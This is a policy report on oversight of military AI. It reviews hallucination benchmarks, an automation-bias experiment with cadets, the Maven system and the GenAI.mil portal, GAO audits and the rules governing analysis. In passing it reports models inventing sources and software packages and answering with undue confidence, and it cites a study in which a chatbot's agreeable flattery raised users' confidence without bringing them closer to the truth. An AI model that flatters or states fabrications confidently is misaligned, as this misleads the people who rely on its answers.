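Researchers gave 13 models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, which most developers use for training. Each model could answer or say it did not know. Another model marked the answers and counted as wrong any it could not verify. The table shows four of the results. The third column is calculated from the first two.

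| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 12.7% | 73.4% | 85.2% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of any model, but also nearly four times as many wrong ones as the large Llama, which declined to answer more than half the questions. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An officer drafting a newsletter might prefer GPT-4o, but a false statement about an enemy port could do more harm than no statement.

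War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, cites these results in an article on the Pentagon's testing of AI. It says that "frontier" (most advanced) models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries and invent answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. The benchmark's own paper does not support this, because the 85 per cent figure is for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and the 94 per cent figure is for Mistral 7B, another small model. The range of 27 to 85 per cent also excludes questions that a model declined to answer.

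Bang and colleagues asked models 8,000 questions about non-existent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, whose names they had made by mixing up real ones. Mistral 7B treated 94.7 per cent of them as real, GPT-4o 65.9 per cent and the large Llama model 11.5 per cent. For invented businesses, events and products, GPT-4o did so in 18.7 per cent of cases. A supply officer who mistypes a part number could plausibly get an answer about a part that does not exist.

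Much of a support tool's work involves text it has been given, such as a fault log, and models are more reliable with such text. Bang and colleagues report a separate test of news summaries in which GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 1.5 per cent in December 2024. In another test, however, the documents did not contain the answer, and models often gave a wrong one with undue confidence instead of indicating that it was missing. Stock records likewise would not contain the answer if an officer asked a model with access to them what the enemy would do next.

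Fewer figures are available for military systems. According to War on the Rocks, in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are two years old and measure object recognition, a task for which the Pentagon acquired the system.

### Results for newer models

Newer models do better on several measures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports how often models gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on questions they did not answer correctly. The rate was 98 to 99 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family and 3 to 4 per cent for the small models in the later GPT-5 family. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11 per cent, while Google's ranged from about 10 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 97 per cent for one of its small Gemma models.

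That improvement may not carry over to longer answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and tested models on a sample of them. Each conversation had two follow-up questions, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the sources. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. (In programming, where sources are rare, it looked for invented software functions and packages.)

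GPT-5 hallucinated at an average rate of 71.8 per cent and the later GPT-5.2 at 58.8 per cent. Extra reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate to 53.8 per cent, and adding web search lowered it further to 38.2 per cent. Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult material, so these rates are not comparable with those in *HalluLens* and are a poor guide to everyday use. But GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which belong to the family that so rarely guessed at short questions, had rates of 85 and 76 per cent here. In a further experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models decline short questions much more often than they hold back in long, open-ended answers, and intelligence assessments are usually long texts.

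Web search removed many of the made-up sources, cutting the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent on research questions. But even with web search, the cited source did not support what the model had written in 29.5 per cent of claims. A reader would have to open the source to find such an error, and a busy logistics section may not have time to do that.

Models in this test were also more likely to admit ignorance about things the researchers had invented than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model's training data usually contains some trace of an obscure fact, enough to prompt a guess. Many facts that matter in military supply are similarly obscure, such as the depth of a minor harbour or the load limit of a provincial bridge.

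There is also evidence that the best models have improved little. Models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that five newer models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned, based on nearly 40,000 responses from each. The best model in a 2024 study had about the same rate as the best newer one, at 3.6 per cent, while the earlier commercial models averaged 5.2 per cent.

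Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the rates may have fallen further. A lower rate also has a drawback, because users soon learn to check everything a tool produces if it is wrong half the time, but may not if it is wrong one time in thirty.

### Advice from a machine or a human analyst

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on automated advice. It can lead people to act on bad advice or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. A maintenance tool with no category for jamming makes the second mistake more likely. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound.

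The largest experiment on this in a military setting covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran it in 2022 in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and among city dwellers in China and Russia. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the experiment and reports a repeat of it with US Army cadets at West Point.

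Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. Once they had answered, an adviser usually offered an opinion, and they could then change their answer. In rounds without advice, they could not. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

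In the nine-country sample, people were more likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also varied with how much people knew about AI, in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident and learning more corrects this. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets on a compulsory course took part in the West Point experiment for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table shows how often each group changed its answer after different kinds of advice.

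| Description of the adviser | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing and training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

(Summary tables elsewhere in the paper give higher overall rates of switching, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, though the ratio between the groups is similar.)

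Cadets changed their minds about half as often as the civilians. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to the cadets, but they switched nearly twice as often when they believed it was well tested. The differences among the young civilians were too small to be statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgement and had better-calibrated trust, possibly because of their training.

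I would be cautious about that conclusion.

In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The civilians' answers were also collected three years earlier, though Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology. The cadets were students who had not yet served as officers.

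Cadets were more likely to follow an adviser described as "extensively tested", although the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so it was no more accurate than the other adviser. The cadets could not have known this, and their preference was reasonable. But it means that one line about a source's testing can change how many people follow it, whether or not the line is informative. A maintenance tool may well have passed extensive tests, all of them on predicting breakdowns. A reader who knows only that it passed might trust its estimate of jamming just as much.

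A system's good record may make over-reliance on it worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Distrusting every machine would not solve the problem. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under stress, rejected the identification and the ship shot the airliner down.

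Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself prevent such errors and sometimes adds to them. US Navy pilots, for example, keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without their input. Kahn thinks armed forces could manage automation bias better than companies do, since they control how their people train and how they test equipment. That is plausible for a system that a force has tested for the job, but if a logistics tool produced an unplanned threat estimate, the force would not have tested the tool for that job or trained people to handle the result.

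### Readers of fluent text

The adviser in the aircraft experiment gave a one-word verdict, but a language model can also give reasons. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes three papers from early 2026 on how this affects people, none of them about officers reading intelligence. Researchers at the Wharton School found that users spent progressively less time checking a model's answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton group found that a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A planner who has already chosen a route and asks a chatbot whether it is safe would be exposed to the same effect.

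The third paper, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, is about how language models make different people's writing sound alike. Co-author Morteza Dehghani told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". An experienced reader can often tell a supply clerk's guess from an analyst's judgement by how each is written. If a model has rewritten both, the reader has to rely on a stated source to tell them apart.

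### Maintenance records and clerical tools

None of these experiments used maintenance logs or supply records, military or civilian. The models worked from forum posts, encyclopaedia articles and distances between cities. Fault logs are repetitive, full of abbreviations and mostly about machines, and it is hard to predict whether a model would infer more or less from them. A fair test would need records from a period when somebody knew what the adversary was doing. Military exercises could provide them, because the organisers know what the opposing force did and when. The records would also need to cover many weeks when that force did nothing. Otherwise the test would overrate the tool, as a search test does when everybody searched for has a match.

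The people in the aircraft experiment knew that they were telling friend from foe and that the adviser was offering an opinion on that. A logistics officer who sees "probable jamming" listed between a tyre shortage and an overdue oil change may not recognise it as an opinion about the enemy. The officer might ignore it as a clerical error, or accept it because people seldom question a stock system's output. Researchers could test this by showing three groups of officers the same sentence, attributed to the intelligence staff (J2) for one group, to the maintenance system for another, and to no source for the third. They could also measure whether months of accurate forecasts about brake pads make officers more likely to believe the same tool about jamming.

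## What is known of the systems in use and of the offices that watch them

Researchers outside the armed forces cannot run tests like these on the systems that military staffs use. The public knows about those systems mostly from officials' speeches, press reports and a few audits. Officials tend to describe what a system is for and how many people use it, while auditors have concentrated on the offices that supervise AI. Neither group has published much about what a supply tool produces or who reads the output.

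### Maven's growth from imagery to supplies and budgets

The Maven Smart System grew out of software for interpreting images. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review the Government Accountability Office (GAO) prepared for Congress and published on 14 October 2026, dates the project to 2017. Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video, which helps commands find things and directs analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens.

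By September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was telling a cybersecurity conference in Washington that the department was finding more uses for Maven in logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. All the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare, already used it to analyse intelligence and operations data. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He wanted a "golden thread" of data running from sensors to decisions, and he spoke of joining up the data of a headquarters' separate directorates, which would include intelligence (J2) and logistics (J4).

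It is unclear how far this has gone. Defense One reports that the Pentagon is finding these uses for Maven and that it "is working to include" readiness, supply-chain and budget considerations. Stanley is the only source for both statements. GAO's description of Maven, published a month later, covers only imagery, but GAO was giving an example of military AI and may not have meant to list everything Maven does, so its description neither confirms nor contradicts Stanley's.

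The expansion Stanley describes runs from intelligence into support functions. An analyst who opens Maven to check how much ammunition the command has left is using friendly supply data for authorised work, which is within the mandate. This report is concerned with the opposite case, in which a supply or maintenance function starts to produce judgements about an adversary, and Stanley did not report any such case.

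### The reverse path

A merged platform still makes the opposite case easier, because supply officers work in a system that also holds data about the enemy, which separate stock systems did not hold.

Adding a function to an existing system may also attract less attention than installing a new one. New software needs permission to run on the department's networks, and Stanley called these approvals a bottleneck, according to Defense One. He said the process could take 18 months from the first announcement to permission to operate, and his office is trying out AI to shorten it. But the approval process gives someone a chance to ask what the software is for, and adding a column to a Maven dashboard might not.

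One function that Stanley wants could bring an estimate of the enemy into a supply forecast. He said the 2026 war with Iran showed that the department needed a better way to plan operations using a 90-day forecast of its munitions. In a hypothetical case, a command has 1,200 interceptor missiles, receives 100 more every 30 days and fires two at each incoming missile.

| Enemy launches per day | Interceptors fired in 90 days | Result |
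|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 600 left on day 90 |
| 10 | 1,800 needed | none left after about day 72 |

Both rows use the same stocks and deliveries and differ only in the assumption about the enemy. When software extends last month's rate of fire into the future, its forecast depends on the enemy having enough missiles to continue and intending to do so. The forecast would be badly wrong if the enemy were nearly out of missiles or were saving them for one large attack.

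A budget officer who reads "interceptors run out on day 72" would probably treat it as a fact about stocks and ask for money to buy more. Another officer might work backwards from the forecast and report that the command expects ten launches a day for the next three months. If the J2 had not supplied the figure of ten, this second officer would be reporting an assessment nobody had made.

Integration could also prevent this if a developer connected the forecast directly to the J2's current estimate of enemy launches, so that supply planners no longer had to guess or rely on an old figure. Stanley's remarks do not specify which design the department has in mind. Even with a good design, the forecast would appear on a screen that staff associate with intelligence. In the West Point experiment, one line about an adviser's testing affected how often cadets followed its advice, and the Maven name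 might similarly make staff more inclined to trust a supply forecast.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's portal for commercial language models. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office) launched it in December 2025 for all military, civilian and contract staff. It started with a version of Google's Gemini and later added tools from OpenAI and xAI.

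Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the number of people using the portal rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The June figure would be about 43 per cent of a workforce of some 3.5 million. The count had passed 1.7 million by the portal's next expansion.

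These are the provider's own figures, since CDAO belongs to Michael's organisation. They also don't define a user, so somebody who logged in once may count the same as somebody who drafts every memo with the portal. Civilian surveys suggest that the gap between counted users and regular users could be large. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than half of the workers had bypassed AI tools.

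Officials have been fairly specific about one use, writing reports that Congress requires. Michael described loading the relevant papers into the tool and getting a draft in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. ChatAI also reports that another official, Jacob Glassman, said in April 2026 that he had told a short-staffed team working on such a report to "use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Both men were talking about saving labour, and neither gave a figure for errors in the drafts. Five hours is not long to check a document that would otherwise take 200 to write. In the *HalluHard* test, even a leading model with web search often cited sources that did not support its claims.

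Drafting of this kind is office work, but some of the reports concern foreign armed forces, such as the one Congress requires every year on Chinese military power. Nothing indicates that anyone has used GenAI.mil to write that report. If somebody did, the model might make a cautious passage firmer or add a new judgement, and lawmakers would read the result as the department's considered view.

CDAO describes the portal's tools as certified for "controlled unclassified information", which is material that the government restricts but does not classify. Staff should therefore not be putting secret reporting into the portal. This reduces the damage from a leak, but it makes any answer about an adversary less reliable. A supply officer who asks whether an enemy will attack a port gets an answer based on the model's training and whatever unclassified files the officer has uploaded. The model cannot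 read the intercepted message that would settle the matter, because that message is on another network, which the J2 can access.

The classification rule also does not exclude the records that matter for aggregation. The Mack Institute warned about tools that search stores of sensitive but unclassified documents, and supply and repair records are often sensitive but unclassified. A user could upload a year of records on delivery delays without breaking the rule, and then ask what they reveal about a rival navy.

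The number of users doesn't show how often this happens. A confident estimate would require studying a sample of what people type into the portal, and no such study is known to be public.

### Tools for supply and repair alone

Even less information is available about the output of tools that serve only logistics or maintenance. The Marine Corps has what it calls a "logistics decision engine". The services use predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will fail so that mechanics can replace it beforehand. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores supplies for all the services, applies AI to its supply data.

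The stated purposes of these tools are all within logistics, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But a logistics tool could still produce judgements about an adversary, depending on its inputs and the categories it can report. To check, an outsider would need a list of each tool's inputs and outputs and the names of the offices that receive its results. Armed forces rarely publish such details, sometimes with good reason.

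The Chinese armed forces are also developing AI for logistics. Foreign researchers study this mainly through procurement notices and military journals, which are better evidence of what the forces want than of what units use. These systems could turn supply data into judgements about an enemy in the same ways, but outsiders are even less likely to find out whether this happens.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

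The most recent independent evidence on American oversight is GAO's October 2026 review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI lawful, safe and trustworthy. A Senate committee had requested the review in a report. GAO traces the approach to ethical principles from 2020 and a May 2021 memorandum that set out six tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in an NPR report that the tenets have limited force: "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

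GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The table gives the main answers, as reported in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
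| Project requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Guidance that creates an oversight body | 9 had it or had begun it |
| Guidance that creates oversight activities | 7 had taken steps |

The answers on monitoring are the most relevant to the accountability gap. If nobody looks at a system's outputs after deployment, nobody will notice if they start to include judgements about an adversary. An answer of "don't know" doesn't necessarily mean that a system will go unmonitored. Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have decided yet.

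The sample is also very small. Three "don't knows" out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, even if GAO had drawn the projects at random. It did not, and it warns that the results do not generalise to the department. GAO reports that officials counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026 and told its auditors that the real total was probably higher.

GAO's sample may include few logistics projects. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten respondents as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Defense Logistics Agency is not among them. KJZZ describes the projects as tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, "and other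 tasks". Most of these are meant to make judgements about an adversary. GAO's survey can't show whether support tools get less supervision than such systems, as one might expect because they seem less dangerous.

Even the seven projects that expected monitoring might miss drift, because drift is a change in how a model is used, and the model itself may not change. Engineers who monitor a maintenance model usually check whether its predictions remain accurate by comparing the failures it predicted with those that occurred. A model could pass this check every month while another staff used its "probable jamming" messages as intelligence. To detect that, somebody would have to monitor who receives the outputs and what they do with them.

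Bot Mutiny reports that two respondents described more practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms. If an Air Force office cannot find out what a vendor trained its model on, it will struggle to establish whether the model contains a hidden estimate of enemy behaviour.

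### The Responsible AI staff and council

A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for the small unit within CDAO that handles Responsible AI, but only three were filled in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) and other press accounts of GAO's review. CDAO officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

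The division's three employees were never expected to inspect all 378 uses of AI themselves, because the department has a "federated" system in which CDAO issues guidance and the services and agencies apply it to their own projects. GAO reports that one of the first steps the department completed was to have each service and agency name or hire someone to lead this work. The staff shortage matters more for questions that involve several organisations, such as what happens when the intelligence staff starts to rely on a logistics tool.

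The Responsible AI Working Council, where staff from across the department discuss such questions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, four of the organisations had problems during that gap that they thought joint discussion could have eased. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that the Joint Staff had difficulty coordinating tasks from the department's 2022 plan, and that the Air Force found it hard to learn from other organisations' practices while it was setting up its own oversight.

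The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter to define its members' duties or set how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could lapse again. GenAI.mil opened only four months after the meetings resumed.

The 2022 plan contained 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and training. EconoTimes reports that CDAO's records showed 29 of them incomplete in April 2026. A minor guide counts the same as a major testing programme, so one cannot tell how much protection the department lacks without knowing which 29 are incomplete.

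A fully staffed office would also have to both promote AI and monitor it, and these jobs can conflict. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI division's task was to accelerate the adoption of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, and to streamline policy barriers. Testing helps adoption when it shows that a tool staff were avoiding is reliable, but if it reveals that a popular tool has an unapproved use, stopping that use would slow adoption.

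The department's January 2026 AI strategy makes speed the priority. In August 2025, the department moved CDAO from the direct supervision of the deputy secretary to that of the under secretary for research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts feared the move would bury the department's AI work, while Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said it allowed the office to move much more quickly. Both views concern how fast the department would adopt AI and leave open whether the office checks AI well.

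GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The department agreed to both, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. That was only eight days after publication, so older recommendations better indicate how quickly the department acts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and recommended a timeline for doing so. According to Bot Mutiny, GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce remained open in May 2026.

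In an earlier review of AI acquisitions, GAO found that the department's policy did not require offices to collect lessons from buying AI. If an Army depot discovered that a commercial maintenance product had begun to flag sabotage, a Navy yard that bought the same product a year later might have to discover this for itself.

### The overdue policy

An earlier audit found that the department had not finished writing its basic AI policy. On 14 November 2024 the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance reported that two documents were overdue. One was a directive to establish the office's responsibilities, due by 1 June 2022, and the other was a more detailed instruction to accompany it. Both were still drafts in June 2024.

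Officials blamed the amount of coordination the directive needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. The DoD Inspector General concluded that people in the department did not clearly understand CDAO's role. The evaluation initially had a wider scope, including how CDAO buys and develops AI products, but the inspectors dropped that part to concentrate on the missing policy. The audit therefore contains no evidence about what any system produced.

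The directive, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024, four days after the audit and almost two and a half years late. It makes the head of CDAO the department's senior official for AI policy and puts that officer in charge of AI assurance, the work of establishing that systems are reliable and safe. The officer can also, in coordination with the under secretary for intelligence and security, authorise defense intelligence components, the parts of the department with a formal intelligence role, to provide analytic tools and AI for wider use in the department. This provision fits the path that Maven has taken, from intelligence to wider use. The list of responsibilities has no matching provision for an office outside intelligence whose tools begin to produce assessments.

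*CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy* (Maher, 2024) described the accompanying instruction as still "upcoming" in November 2024, and no published version has been found. Its draft number, 8410.dd, was a placeholder, and the directive's number changed from 5105.UW to 5105.89 on publication. The department may therefore have issued the instruction under another number or moved its contents elsewhere.

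Parts of the Department of Defense have written narrower rules. The department's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) governs AI in press and public relations work. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's combat aircraft and crews for operations, issued a 31-page mandatory instruction, *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026).

A Pentagon rule in effect since 8 September 2026 holds developers fully accountable for code that an AI tool writes or changes, and requires them to treat that code as unverified. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety, and each project must keep a record of the models and versions it used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a programmer at a depot uses AI to write a maintenance tool, the rule covers the tool's code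 but not the assessments the tool later produces, such as one that the enemy is probably jamming a road.

### The search for a traced case

No known public inquiry has traced a military decision to an unauthorised judgement about an adversary produced by a logistics or maintenance tool. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unrecognised or unreported. GAO asked about governance and the Inspector General examined policy documents, and neither audit was designed to find such a case.

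The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred. If ten had occurred and each had a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that none would be public is about 60 per cent (0.95 to the tenth power). If each had a 30 per cent chance, that probability would be under 3 per cent, and the lack of a known case would be much stronger evidence. The real chance is unknown but probably low, because the operational records are usually classified and a map symbol or a line in a briefing may not reveal which system it came from.

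The 2026 war with Iran is an obvious place to look, because American forces relied on Maven and, by Stanley's account, had trouble planning around their stocks of munitions. Members of Congress requested inquiries in 2026, but their requests do not establish what happened. An inquiry might also examine targeting, which is a different problem. Defense One recounts that Maven drew attention early in the war for helping forces strike thousands of targets in quick succession. The department acquired Maven partly to identify targets, so even a proven error there would be a failure of an authorised system. To find a case involving a support tool, investigators would have to start from a decision about a convoy, a depot or a stock of missiles, ask what the commander believed about the enemy, and trace that belief to the software or person it came from.

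## What the directives cover and where they stop

In the jamming example, investigators who traced the commander's belief to a maintenance tool would still find it difficult to say which rule somebody had broken. American rules cover autonomous weapons, information about Americans, the work of intelligence analysts and the use of AI in press offices, but most of them do not apply to a tool that logs broken receivers for a supply section.

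The rules come from several authorities. The President issues executive orders and memorandums. The Director of National Intelligence issues the Intelligence Community Directives, which bind the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department issues directives that set policy, and instructions and manuals that explain how to carry it out. The department can change or waive its own documents, but not a law or an order from the President.

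### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best known of the Department of Defense's AI rules. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. It applies to every part of the department, but Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the department fields it. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden missile attack. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. This is a change-of-use review, a fresh approval required when a system's purpose,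 users, data or outputs change. If a similar rule covered maintenance tools, adding "jamming" to a tool's list of possible causes would at least raise the question of whether the tool had acquired a new mission.

But the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. If the commander fired a guided missile at the supposed jammer, the directive would require whoever authorised the shot to take "appropriate care", but it would set no standard for the estimate that led to the shot.

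In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive also leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. They argue that officials have paid little attention to such software because they assume it preserves human judgement, although it shapes the options before anyone sees them. They want the department to extend the directive so that a named person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force, and to require staff to keep logs that an auditor could read. These changes would help with Maven's targeting functions, but a tool that recommends replacing receivers or sending a convoy by a longer route would still be outside the directive.

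The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update within 90 days. The Pentagon was still revising the directive in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian article that relays Washington Post reporting, so the 2023 version presumably remains in force. The update must ensure the deliberate adoption of "AI systems that respect the chain of command". That phrase is broad enough to include systems other than weapons, so the Pentagon could broaden the directive if it wished.

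### Information about Americans

Much of what American officials call intelligence oversight exists to protect Americans from their own government. Feldman's *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), an article in a national security law journal, describes Executive Order 12333 of 1981 as still the central authority on how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information. The order's strictest provisions concern "United States persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the country. An agency may handle information about them only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.

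The Defense Department's procedures are in Manual 5240.01 (2016). A component's duties begin when it has "collected" information, which generally means received it. Data that only pass through a system, or that someone views without saving or using, do not count. The component must limit identifying details in collected information, keep the information only as long as necessary and control who else receives it.

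Three shorter directives accompany the manual. Directive 5240.01 sets the department's general policy on intelligence activities. Directive 5148.13 requires personnel to report "questionable intelligence activities", meaning those that may break a law, an order or a policy. Directive 5200.27, issued in 1980, applies to components outside intelligence. It limits the information they may gather and keep about people and organisations unconnected with the department, mainly those in the United States and American citizens abroad.

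In the example of the purchasing tool that noticed a shortage of bearings, suppose the haulier with no free trailers is an American company. If an intelligence component received the haulier's records, Manual 5240.01 would govern how long it kept them and who could see them. The manual is meant to protect the haulier, so it does not test the component's conclusions. A component could follow every line of it and still conclude, wrongly, that an adversary was overhauling its warships.

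Oversight has gaps in both the protection of citizens and the quality of analysis, which people often discuss as a single problem. Feldman is concerned with the first. In November 2024 ODNI issued interim guidance on how the old rules apply to large AI models. Under the guidance, buying a commercial model does not count as "collecting" everything in its training data. But an agency that trains the model further on data the rules cover must follow the rules on querying, keeping and sharing those data. Feldman argues that applying these rules to a model makes no sense, because training turns records into numerical weights and leaves nothing that an official could find and delete. He expects cautious agencies to stop adapting models themselves and rely on commercial ones that they cannot inspect.

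He acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which would be a real breach of privacy, but thinks that filters, testing and logs can control this. ODNI promised to review the guidance every six months but, according to Feldman, has not published a revision.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) criticises a wider gap in the protection of citizens. The armed forces buy commercial datasets in bulk, including Americans' personal information, without judicial oversight. Anthropic tried to forbid the use of its Claude models to analyse such data, but the Pentagon rejected the restriction. Even if Congress banned these purchases, nobody would be checking the maintenance tool's estimate of a 69 per cent chance of enemy jamming.

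### The quality of analysis

ICD 203, which sets the analytic standards, binds the 18 organisations of the intelligence community. Several of these, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), are part of the Defense Department. The department extends the standards to other headquarters through Instruction 3115.17, *Management and Oversight of DoD All-Source Analysis* (2016). All-source analysis draws on every available kind of intelligence, from intercepted messages to satellite images. The instruction requires such analysis to be consistent with ICD 203 "as appropriate to the level and type of analysis being performed".

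The head of DIA, or a designated official, monitors whether products meet the standards. DIA also manages the training and certification of all-source analysts, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD General Intelligence Training and Certification*. An intelligence section (J2) at a joint command therefore has standards to meet, and someone outside the command is supposed to notice if it doesn't meet them.

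The instruction is addressed to every component of the department, but it covers analysis "in production of Defense Intelligence" and treats offices outside intelligence, such as a supply section, as customers. It required the under secretary then responsible for acquisition, technology and logistics to send the analysts a list of what the office needed to know, and to set up procedures to evaluate how well they answered. It makes no provision for a logistics office that answers its own question. A tool that compares receiver faults does not perform all-source analysis either, since it has only one source.

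A newer edition may have replaced the instruction. The department last amended it in 2020 and still had it on its website in April 2025, but a document catalogue lists the 2016 edition as inactive. The text was already out of date, since it gives duties to a logistics post that ended in 2018.

For AI in particular, the intelligence agencies have ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (ICD 505), which the director signed on 17 January 2025. It requires much that a supply section lacks:

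- Each agency must approve proposals to use or reuse an AI system and make sure that the system suits the particular use.
- It must have a process for establishing who is accountable for unexpected or inaccurate outputs, and it must audit its systems periodically.
- It must inform recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent this.
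- Its staff must be able to challenge and reject what an AI system recommends, and they remain accountable for analysis that draws on it.

The directive also requires agencies to design AI, where relevant, so that analysts can follow ICD 203 and the sourcing rules in ICD 206. If the directive covered the maintenance tool, the dashboard would have to indicate that AI had produced the amber triangle, and the intelligence staff (J2) would know what kind of source they were quoting.

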